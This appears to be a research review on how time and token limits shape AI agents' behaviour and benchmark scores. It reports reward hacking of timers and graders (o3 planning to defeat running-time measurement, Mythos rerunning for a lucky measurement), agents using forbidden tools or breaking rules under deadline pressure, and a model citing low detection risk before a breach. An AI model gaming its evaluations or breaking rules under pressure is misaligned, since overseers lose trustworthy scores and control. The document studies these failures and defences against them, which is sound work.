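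Masking infrastructure failures carries a similar risk if the agent can cause them. Some agents in *MLE-bench* crashed their own runs by using too much memory, apparently by accident. If a trainer discarded those runs as machine faults, the agents would face no penalty for the crash or for the failing work before it. A trainer can guard against this by recording the cause of each crash and masking only the crashes that the agent couldn't have caused.

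### Keeping the limit and clock out of reach

In most of these cases, the agent could change a limit or clock, or its score depended on when the run ended or how long its code took. The simplest protection against tampering is to keep the limit and the clock outside the sandbox. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used a monotonic timer, which never runs backwards even if someone resets the computer's date. They also kept the grader outside the sandbox and ran it only after the agent's session ended.

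A time limit set outside the agent can still be flexible. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that runs studies with human participants, in which the coding agent sets the timeout for its own code, up to a fixed ceiling. The agent can therefore give a slow statistical model more time without having to work around the limit.

*CodeScientist* (2025), another system for automated research, runs each experiment in a container that enforces a limit of 7,200 seconds. The system still reports any results saved by then. Its instructions advise an agent that hits the limit to use less data and say so, rather than change the method. This gives the agent a legitimate way to save time, which *The AI Scientist* apparently didn't offer alongside its limit.

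Speed tests are harder to protect because the agent's program has to run on the machine that times it. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code on another type of AI chip, requires the evaluator to control every part of the measurement and rejects any run whose timing is no longer reliable. *SOL-ExecBench* runs each program in a separate process and checks that the timing functions haven't changed. It also estimates the shortest time the hardware could take and inspects any program that appears to run faster than that. A modest fake speedup would pass that check, so the others are still necessary.

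After the competition organisers added similar defences, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37%, according to *KernelGuard*. The true rate may be higher, since these figures include only detected hacks. Defences can also rule out honest work. *SOL-ExecBench* bans using several queues at once, although some legitimate programs run faster that way.

The evaluator has to time everything the program needs to do, including preparation, because moving the clock outside the sandbox wouldn't have stopped Mythos from shifting work outside the timed section. The evaluator should also take the measurements, so that an agent can't pick its luckiest result. *SOL-ExecBench* reports an average over three trials of 50 timed repeats each.

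### Intent or ordinary optimisation

An agent can exploit a clock without knowing that it is cheating. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, and training reinforced whatever raised its score. Dharna and colleagues argue that, under optimisation, a guardrail is one more part of the environment.

The same interpretation fits *The AI Scientist*. Its developers forgot to create a results folder for one set of experiments, and the system detected and fixed the error in every successful run. It may have treated its time limit as the same sort of problem, another obstacle to running its code.

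More recent models seem more aware of what they are doing. After o3 planned to stop the scorer from measuring its running time, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. Mythos described its reruns as "same code, lucky measurement". The agent in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reasoned that changing the timing script would be simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm.

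Instructions made little difference either. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's results from 20 attempts with each version of a prompt on another speed task:

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts in which o3 planned to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

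With so few attempts, the differences between the rows could easily be chance, but o3 clearly went on hacking after instructions not to.

It may be wrong to call this intent. A model that recognises a violation when asked may not have been considering the user's wishes as it worked. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks followed the user's intentions. Rogero also cites *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which found that 72% of hacking episodes included a written rationale and that models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

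The two readings are compatible. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so the behaviour is probably a habit from training. Ordinary optimisation could have created that habit even in a model that understands people don't want it. This would explain the evidence about o3 without assuming that o3 wanted to escape control. People are tempted too, and METR found that on rare occasions the human experts who attempted its tasks didn't start their clocks on time.

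If a developer punishes an agent for the hacks that a monitor detects, the agent could learn to hide them, whether or not it understood that it was cheating. METR suggests fixing the scoring code instead, so that the exploit no longer raises the agent's score.

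## Whether time pressure makes agents break safety rules

Safety rules often require steps that take time, such as asking for permission, so a stated deadline might make a trained agent break rules it would otherwise follow. Training under tight limits might also teach an agent to skip those steps even when it has plenty of time. Nearly all the published evidence is about stated deadlines.

### Forbidden tools under rising pressure

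*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models use a forbidden tool under pressure to finish a task. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or taking control of other systems). Each scenario has six versions, one for each kind of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, weak oversight, threats to the agent and offers of power.

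The agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one. It is told that either would complete the task, and what harm the forbidden one would do. Both tools are simulated, so neither can do real harm. But every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, with a note that the fault is in the software behind the tool, not in the agent's request.

The agent first gets up to 12 turns with no pressure. It then receives 12 messages of rising intensity, with up to 12 turns after each, so a run can last 156 turns. The messages also come from more senior sources over time, starting with automated notices and ending with board members. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has been through every message.

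Each kind of pressure has five components, and each component has 11 levels, from 0 (no pressure) to 10 (catastrophe). The messages use only levels 1 to 9. For time, the components are:

| Component | Level 1 | Level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the deadline | Over six months | Under an hour |
| Operational loss from delay | Under 5% | Over 95% |
| Urgency | Standard | 50 times standard |
| Resources on offer | 105% of normal | Over 2,000% of normal |
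| Progress checks | Monthly | Every second |

The agent is offered more resources as the deadline approaches. The detailed definitions classify a reduction in a task's allotted time as scarce resources, so the time category doesn't cover every kind of time limit.

Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models. The table shows how often some of them used the forbidden tool:

| Model | Before any pressure | After all messages, average of six kinds | After all messages, time only |
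|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

Time pressure was about as effective as the other kinds of pressure, whose averages ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for money. But every message in all six categories also mentioned a deadline, which came closer each time, so the comparison can't show how much a deadline adds.

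One published run combined time pressure with other pressures. Gemini 2.0 Flash was auditing an encryption system when it received a message saying it had 96 hours to finish and that unauthorised actions had about a 9% chance of being detected. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the deadline, the low risk of detection and that "the safe path is blocked", and then it used a tool it was forbidden to use.

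The timing of the breaches also makes the deadline look less important. Averaged across the models, 35% of breaches came before any pressure message and another 23% after the first one, when the deadline was more than six months away. A deadline that distant puts hardly any time pressure on an agent, so these early breaches must largely have other causes. Only 3.6% of breaches came after the last two messages, with less than an hour left, but this doesn't mean that urgent deadlines are harmless, because the agents still going at that point had resisted all the earlier messages.

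One possible cause is that the agent had more chances to break the rule. The score before any pressure covers at most 12 turns, while the final score covers up to 156. A fairer control would send as many neutral messages as the test sends pressuring ones. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) includes such a control in a test of research proposals, comparing neutral follow-up prompts with ones that push for more novel or publishable ideas.

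When Sehwag and colleagues also gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, its average use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's use rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

### When following the rules means failing

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) defines "agentic pressure" as the tension that emerges when an agent can't carry out its task within the rules. The paper lists three sources: shortages of resources, including time and steps; obstacles in the environment, such as a tool that keeps failing; and users who plead, threaten or stress the task's urgency.

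Jiang and Tang began with TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips under constraints such as a budget. Standard tests of this kind last 10 to 20 steps. Jiang and Tang extended the runs to more than 50 steps without feedback and, separately, made the tools unreliable. With either change, the agents met the constraints less often, especially those the user had stated explicitly. The longer runs gave agents more room to work, so a generous limit doesn't guarantee careful behaviour.

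Jiang and Tang's main experiment used TravelPlanner, a web benchmark, a tool-use benchmark and a medical scenario, with tasks in which the user's goal conflicted with a rule. In one task, a user must reach Tokyo by 09:00 and the rules forbid air travel, but the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent tried the trains, found that none would arrive in time and decided to book a flight "as an exception".

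The table gives the average share of applicable rules that agents followed at each step. The last column shows the effect of "pressure isolation", which keeps urgent wording and failed attempts away from the part of the agent that plans.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure with isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% |
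| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |

Isolation recovered about 40% of the loss for Gemini but only 10% for GPT-4o. Isolation removes both urgency and failure, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the loss. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan first didn't help, and its rule-following under high pressure was slightly lower, at 52.9%.

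Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o fits this account because its success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0% under pressure. But Gemini's fell from 66.3% to 58.5%, and both Qwen models also did worse, so breaking rules often brought no overall gain.

Jiang and Tang also asked GPT-4o to rate how strongly each agent's reasoning justified breaking a rule, on a scale from 0 to 5. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6, Gemini 4.4 and GPT-4o 4.6. They conclude that stronger models make better excuses, while weaker ones lose track of the rules. The results table doesn't separate scores for low and high pressure, so it can't show how much the justifications changed. GPT-4o may also be a poor judge of its own reasoning.

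### Urgent tasks and impossible tasks

When the safe tool is broken or the train connection is missing, the agent can't finish the task within the rules, however much time it has. If it then breaks a rule, the deadline may have had little influence on that choice.

A follow-up paper helps to explain why this matters. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, describe pressure P as depending on

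(work still required / resources left) × social pressure

They suggest that pressure rises sharply as time runs out, even on an easy task, but this is true only if the remaining work doesn't shrink as well. An agent that needs two turns and has four left is in the same position as one that needs 20 and has 40.

In their model, the agent chooses the action with the lowest loss:

loss = P × chance that the action fails + λ if the action breaks a rule

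Here λ is the penalty for a breach. The paper says the agent will break the rule once P exceeds λ. But if we compare the loss of a safe action with that of a breach, the breach wins only when

P × (chance that the safe action fails − chance that the breach fails) > λ

The two conditions match only if the safe action is certain to fail and the breach is certain to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 2, λ is 1 and the breach always works. If the safe action can't succeed, the left side is 2 and the agent breaks the rule. The left side drops to 0.6 if the safe action fails only 30% of the time, so the agent follows the rule under the same pressure.

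Jiang and colleagues present these formulas as a conceptual sketch and don't fit them to data. Their main results for GPT-4o are the same as in the earlier paper, so they aren't a second measurement.

Better evidence comes from Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. They ran eight models for 30 periods as portfolio managers and as employers setting wages. The performance target got harder every ten periods in one set of runs and stayed the same in a matched set. No agent broke the rules in the runs with the fixed target.

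| Average share of actions that broke the rule | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio limit | 0% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Legal minimum wage | 0% | 0% | 43.8% |

Pressure to perform had little effect until the target conflicted with the rule. In the portfolio task, models began breaking the rules once no permitted trade could meet the target. In the wage task, the target became harder in the second phase, but no model broke the law until the final phase, when the target was 2,200 yuan and the legal minimum was 2,320.

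Models differed a lot in what they did next. GPT-5.4 exceeded the portfolio limit in every trade it made after the first phase, but never paid less than the minimum wage. The violation rates leave out periods in which the agent took no action, so an agent that held back nine times and broke the rule once would have a rate of 100%.

Models can cheat on impossible tasks even without added pressure. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and frontier models of the time did so frequently. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a signal in a model's internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going. Researchers told the model that its fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. The signal rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but didn't rise comparably with the number of seconds. That fits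 the idea that repeated failure matters more than time, although the model was told how long a finished test had taken, not how much time it had left.

Jiang and Tang offer some evidence on the other side. They report that an agent facing the same travel deadlock without the urgent wording refused and explained that no permitted route was available. If this holds generally, urgency matters even when the task is impossible either way. But they present the result as a case study and don't say how often it happened.

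### How to isolate the effect of time

A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the same feasible task and change only the budget. Suppose a task takes 20 turns if the agent follows every rule, and a forbidden shortcut takes five. Four conditions would separate the possible causes:

| Condition | Turns allowed | Can the agent finish within the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 60 | Yes |
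| Tight but sufficient | 25 | Yes |
| Too little time | 10 | No |
| Plenty of time, safe route blocked | 60 | No |

Comparing the first two rows would isolate the effect of time pressure, and the last row would isolate the effect of impossibility. The third row combines both effects, but it is still worth testing because real deadlines are sometimes too short for anyone to follow the rules.

Apart from the budget, the wording of the instructions and the number of messages would have to stay the same across conditions. The researchers should also report breaches as a share of all runs, and count refusals and honest reports of failure separately. If breaches are rare, the samples would need to be large. For example, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take roughly 430 runs per condition, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding it.

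Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often agents break safety rules under tighter and looser limits. Liu and colleagues gave a search agent either 30 or 100 calls for the same questions, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied the requested running time on the same tasks. Neither team measured rule-breaking.

*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) studies a related problem. It finds that agents about to submit their work tend to hand in answers that look complete but leave some requirements unmet. The researchers could influence this tendency by changing the model's internal activity, but they don't claim to have found its only cause. Being close to submission also isn't the same as being short of time, and a missed requirement is usually less serious than a broken safety rule.

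*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an automated safety test, describes 19 failures in which agents misread what the user wanted. Typically, an agent under a deadline treated an exploratory or ambiguous request as permission to act, and changed something without asking. One might expect a tight limit to cause similar behaviour, since the agent could presumably have asked first. But an analysis of failures can't show how often the same agents would have acted without the deadline.

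### Results on newer models

The models in PropensityBench date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have done much better in some related tests. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office tasks, such as processing invoices. The agent had to complete a whole queue, but one item could be completed only with a forbidden tool. The agent never used that tool in 840 runs.

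An agent that can't complete a task within the rules therefore doesn't always break them. But these tasks were easy, the rules clearly told the agent to set the blocked item aside, and nobody pressed it to hurry. In just 30 runs, the agent learned while the item was still open that using the forbidden tool would count towards its target. It broke no rules in those runs, but with so few of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

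*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as customer-service agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Simulated users claimed authority, repeated their demands or cited sources. Five of the models, including two versions of GPT-6, never broke the rule. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, broke it mainly when users claimed authority. Some of the five that never broke the rule readily gave up correct answers to factual questions when users challenged them, so a model that gives way in conversation won't necessarily do so in its actions.

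The two studies give good reason not to apply the 2025 percentages to current models. But neither included a deadline, so they don't show how current models behave when time is short.

### Whether the limit is to blame

One view is that an agent that breaks a safety rule under a deadline is at fault, because it can always refuse or report that it has failed, and that changing the deadline would only hide the problem.

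When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, they answered "no" over 99% of the time on average. Many could also give up, and GPT-4o did so at 52.1% of pressure levels. In one of Ling and colleagues' tests, all eight models refused when a user directly asked them to exceed a portfolio limit. When they had only a target for returns, two of them exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions. Those two could evidently follow the rule, and a longer deadline wouldn't have fixed whatever stopped them from following it.

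But some tests limited agents' ability to refuse. In PropensityBench, an agent that gave up immediately received the next, more forceful message, and it could end the run early only by using the forbidden tool. Agents also have to recognise that a task is impossible before they can report it. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often continue when they lack a tool the task requires, using two to five times as many tokens as they would by stopping early. Training with a pass/fail reward also gives them little reason to report that a task is impossible.

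Even when an agent is to blame for breaking a safety rule, the time limit may make such breaches more common. A courier who speeds to meet a delivery schedule is responsible for speeding, but a more realistic schedule might prevent accidents. Developers can change both the agent and its limits, so they need to know the effect of each.

### Habits from training

All of these experiments tested models that had already been trained, so they provide very little evidence about whether training under tight limits makes an agent more likely to break rules. The same math that explains why agents learn to rush suggests that it could, when following a rule uses up turns and the grader doesn't detect violations.

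Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same agent on the same tasks, capping one at 60 turns and the other at 150. The tasks would include rules that take time to follow, such as asking before deleting anything. Both copies would then get new tasks with 150 turns and no mention of a deadline. If the copy trained with 60 turns broke more rules, the difference would have to come from its training, since neither copy would be short of time in the test.

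## How limits distort benchmark results

When a benchmark has a time limit, an agent's score depends partly on how quickly a server generates its text and how quickly a machine runs its commands, although people usually read the score as a measure of the agent's ability.

Suppose an agent has to write 150,000 tokens to solve a task, and the limit is one hour. On a server that generates 60 tokens per second, it finishes in 42 minutes. At 30 tokens per second it would need 83 minutes, so it runs out of time and scores zero, although the model and the task are the same. If running commands takes another 20 minutes, the agent needs 62 minutes even on the faster server and fails there too.

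The effect on a whole benchmark can be large. In an invented example, an agent can solve 80% of the tasks, and the lengths of its solutions are evenly spread between 50,000 and 250,000 tokens. In an hour, the fast server generates 216,000 tokens and the slow one 108,000. Ignoring the time for commands, the agent scores 66% on the fast server and 23% on the slow one. Anyone who saw only the scores would probably think they came from two very different models.

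### The caps on Atari games

Researchers argued about this when Atari games were the standard test for reinforcement learning. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) capped each game at five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, while other researchers allowed 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. In a game that awards points for as long as the player survives, the longer cap could give the same good agent a score six times as high.

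A cap can also hide differences between agents. If two agents score at the same rate, but one can survive for 40 minutes and the other for 40 hours, they get the same result under any cap shorter than 40 minutes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, proposed removing the cap and comparing agents with human world records, some of which took many hours of play. Their protocol ends a game when the agent has gone five minutes without any reward, which stops a stuck agent but lets one that scores slowly keep playing.

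### What the Terminal-Bench audit found

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. In version 2.0, task contributors set limits on time, memory and processors based on their own use. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited that version and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, even though people and language models had reviewed the benchmark before its release. In 16 tasks the instructions and the tests disagreed, 12 had broken because outside software or websites had changed, and 8 had problems with the environment, such as too little memory. Some tasks had more than one defect.

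Some of the limits were so tight that the benchmark's own reference solution hit them. In the repaired version, 2.1, the maintainers raised these limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. This guarantees that the reference solution fits, but an agent that takes a longer route to a correct answer may still run out of time.

Across 19 agents, the repairs raised scores by as much as 12 percentage points. The ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, and no agent moved more than three places. Most of the change came from correcting tests that had rejected valid answers. Five tasks with such tests accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The pass rate on one of them, training an image classifier, rose from 5% to 69%, but that task also received more time, memory and processors, so the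 gain may have several causes.

Agents on that task could also see so many processor cores that their parallel builds ran out of memory. The Chinese developer Z.ai had fixed this in an earlier audit by hiding some of the cores. With this and other fixes to the environment, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark rose from 52.4% to 57.9%.

Even after the repairs, more than half of all failed runs under version 2.1's standard limits ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code. But a run that timed out might have failed even with more time, so Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times as long.

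Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. With the extra time, that gap closed, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower, not because it was less able to complete the tasks.

Smaller open models such as Gemma 4 31B solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but levelled off below the stronger models. By then most agents rarely timed out, so their remaining failures are better evidence of what they can't do.

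### Setting the limit after watching the runs

In August 2026, the maintainers released Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets its limits differently. Following a method from an Anthropic article on infrastructure noise, they first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than agents were likely to need. They then chose lower limits that still didn't affect the scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour timeout, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The agent in the opening example would finish its 150,000 tokens within eight hours on any server that generates more than about five tokens per second.

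Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, another Anthropic model. It sometimes hit the eight-hour limit. It also sometimes exceeded the cap on tokens in a single output, which could lower its score even with a relaxed time limit. A setting that allows outputs of up to 128,000 tokens might have helped, but the maintainers hadn't switched it on.

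The maintainers also changed their version numbering. Any change to an agent's resources now requires a new major version, and everyone has to rerun their agents. If only the tests change, evaluators can regrade the old runs. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* already lists version 4.1, with 66 tasks. Under the new numbering, results from 4.0 should need only regrading to be comparable with results from 4.1.

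### How evaluators count runs that were cut off

Two evaluators can watch the same runs and publish different scores, because each must decide how to score a timeout. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 50 pass, 20 finish with a wrong answer, 20 time out and 10 fail because of an infrastructure fault. Two of the timed-out runs had already produced correct work.

| Counting rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Every run counts, and only finished runs can pass | 50% |
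| Leave out infrastructure faults, count timeouts as failures | 56% |
| Leave out infrastructure faults, grade whatever a timed-out run left | 58% |
| Leave out infrastructure faults and timeouts | 71% |

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, uses the rule in the second row for DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks from the company Datacurve. (Together AI has a coding agent with the same name.) Agent timeouts and context-window failures count against the agent, but errors by the model's provider or the infrastructure don't.

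Buchanan and colleagues used the rule in the third row when they analysed failures on Terminal-Bench, grading the state each timed-out agent had left. Of those runs, 11.8% passed. They also excluded about 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure errors. With so many exclusions, small differences in how evaluators classify errors could noticeably change a score.

As in training, a slow server can cause timeouts that count against the agent. Leaving out all timeouts, as in the last row of the table, would avoid that unfairness but recreate the problem Zhou and colleagues found with masking, because an agent that finished only its easiest runs could rank first.

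### METR's token budgets

METR measures agents by their time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

Because the horizon measures task difficulty, METR tries to set budgets high enough that they don't affect it. According to METR's (2026) review of ways to measure ability, the original study gave models "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each agent now attempts every task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR then checks whether the model had enough tokens.

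In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked how the token budget affected the model's measured time horizon. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because the interface it used made the harness consume more tokens per action. The model's horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and the benefit of extra tokens was modest beyond 5 million. To plot the horizon at smaller budgets, METR counted every run still unfinished at a given budget as a failure.

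For some models, the plotted horizon jumps near the end of the token budget. The harness reminds agents to submit when they have almost run out of tokens, and some evidently already had an answer they hadn't submitted. An agent with a budget of 5 million tokens would have received that reminder just before 5 million, but the same agent with a budget of 32 million was still working at that point and counted as a failure. Using a run with a large budget to estimate the score at a smaller one can therefore give too low a score. METR also notes in its review that people and agents may choose a different strategy if they expect to work for a day rather than a week, but says it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

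### Scores plotted against budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* examines how much the choice of budget matters. In it, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks and reused earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Agents could use millions of tokens per run, and the harness summarised older context to make room. Agents could also submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they received only confirmation that the harness had saved it.

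To draw the curve, the researchers record the score sᵢ that run i eventually earns and the number of tokens κᵢ it had used when it first earned it. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

- Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ, if κᵢ ≤ t
- Sᵢ(t) = 0, otherwise

The curve shows the average score over all runs at each token budget. Suppose an agent first submits a correct answer after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 12 million tokens in four of five runs, and never does in the fifth. Its score is 40% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% at 5 million and 80% at 20 million. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million would report half the score the agent reaches at 20 million.

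The table shows the average gain when the budget rises from the top of the usual published range to the largest tested. The last column, calculated from the others, estimates the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
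| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models gain little on the two software benchmarks from budgets larger than the usual ones. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, though, scores rose quickly for a budget increase of only 37%. The nine-point estimate is rough because the gain varied a lot between models. But all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, so the researchers hadn't found where the gains stop.

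The size of the gains also depends on the generous scoring, which gives a run credit if any of its answers is correct, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. Telling agents whether each answer was correct also increased their gain from the larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam, from 8.3 points to 15.5. People using agents on real problems usually can't give them this feedback.

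A larger budget also does nothing for an agent that ends the run itself, as many did on PaperBench and MLE-bench.

### Underestimating dangerous abilities

Governments and developers test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. In these tests, a score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high.

AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private cybersecurity tests with much larger budgets. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget for each attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Models released since November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older models, whose success rates tended to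 level off.

An attacker could easily afford these budgets. An attempt at AISI's full limit cost about 10 dollars on average and always less than 60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer's rules required extra safeguards at 20%, a test with 2 million tokens would not show that they were needed.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that models had longer time horizons when given larger token budgets. AISI measured the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter threshold than the one in METR's main measure. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the cybersecurity horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the trend for models released over the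 previous year was about 60% steeper.

AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. It compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, covering 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the most worrying. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

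The budget can't be the only obstacle, however. If it were, the formula implies that 20 times as many tokens would make the horizon at least 20 times as long, but it became only about seven times as long. The models presumably still fail many of the longer tasks because they make mistakes or can't find an approach that works.

The cybersecurity results may not apply elsewhere. AISI points to METR's software tests as a case where scores may not keep rising with the budget, and every model's HealthBench score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. But METR's figure of 5 million tokens comes from a 2025 model, and newer models may benefit from larger budgets on the same tasks.

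### When the ranking depends on the budget

An evaluator can decide which of two agents wins by choosing the token budget, perhaps without realising it, because one agent's score may rise faster with budget than the other's. In an invented example, agent F scores 50% with 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase, while agent G scores 40% and gains 20 points. F leads by 25 points at 100,000 tokens, the two are level at about 4.6 million, and G leads by 5 points at 10 million.

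Buchanan and colleagues found something similar on Terminal-Bench. GLM 5.1, an open model, solved many tasks with small budgets, while GPT-5.4 needed more tokens to reach a high score. On version 2.0, GPT-5.4 apparently led at the largest budgets. After the repairs, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks and overtook GPT-5.4. The harness may partly explain GLM 5.1's lead at small budgets, since GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 ran in the slower Terminus-2. The curves show the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which is higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

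The curves for agents and people can cross as well. METR's review describes a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the largest sum at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better than people with a small budget but gain less from a bigger one. A test with a low spending limit would then favour the agent, while a high limit would favour the person. If an agent does better at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value.

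### The case for keeping limits

People who use agents care about speed and cost. When a website is down, a repair that takes ten minutes is worth more than one that takes eight hours, so a benchmark with a short time limit measures something the site's operator needs to know. The limit is fair as long as the server runs at about the speed the operator would get.

Without any limit, developers can also raise their scores by spending more. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), quoted in METR's review, reports that AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost nothing on the first try, over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Comparing AlphaCode's million-try score with another system's first-try score would mostly show which developer had spent more.

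The philosopher Toby Ord has asked how the hourly cost of agents is changing as their time horizons grow. A person costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. If an agent's costs rise faster than that, a longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean the agent has become cheaper than a person on long tasks.

A limit can also keep a benchmark useful once models get good at it. METR's review cites a test in which AISI could tell models apart with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, although the time horizons it measured were shorter than the models' true ones. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons.

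Evaluators can include costs without choosing one fixed limit. Irregular suggests cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. METR's review describes an alternative, a score adjusted for spending. In the simplest case, where a success is worth V dollars and s(x) is the success rate at a budget of x dollars, it is

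adjusted score = highest value of s(x) − x / V

The table applies both measures to a hypothetical agent that always uses its whole budget. The last two columns show s(x) − x / V at each budget.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | If a success is worth $40 | If a success is worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | $20 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| $4 | 40% | $10 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
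| $10 | 50% | $20 | 25.0% | 49.0% |

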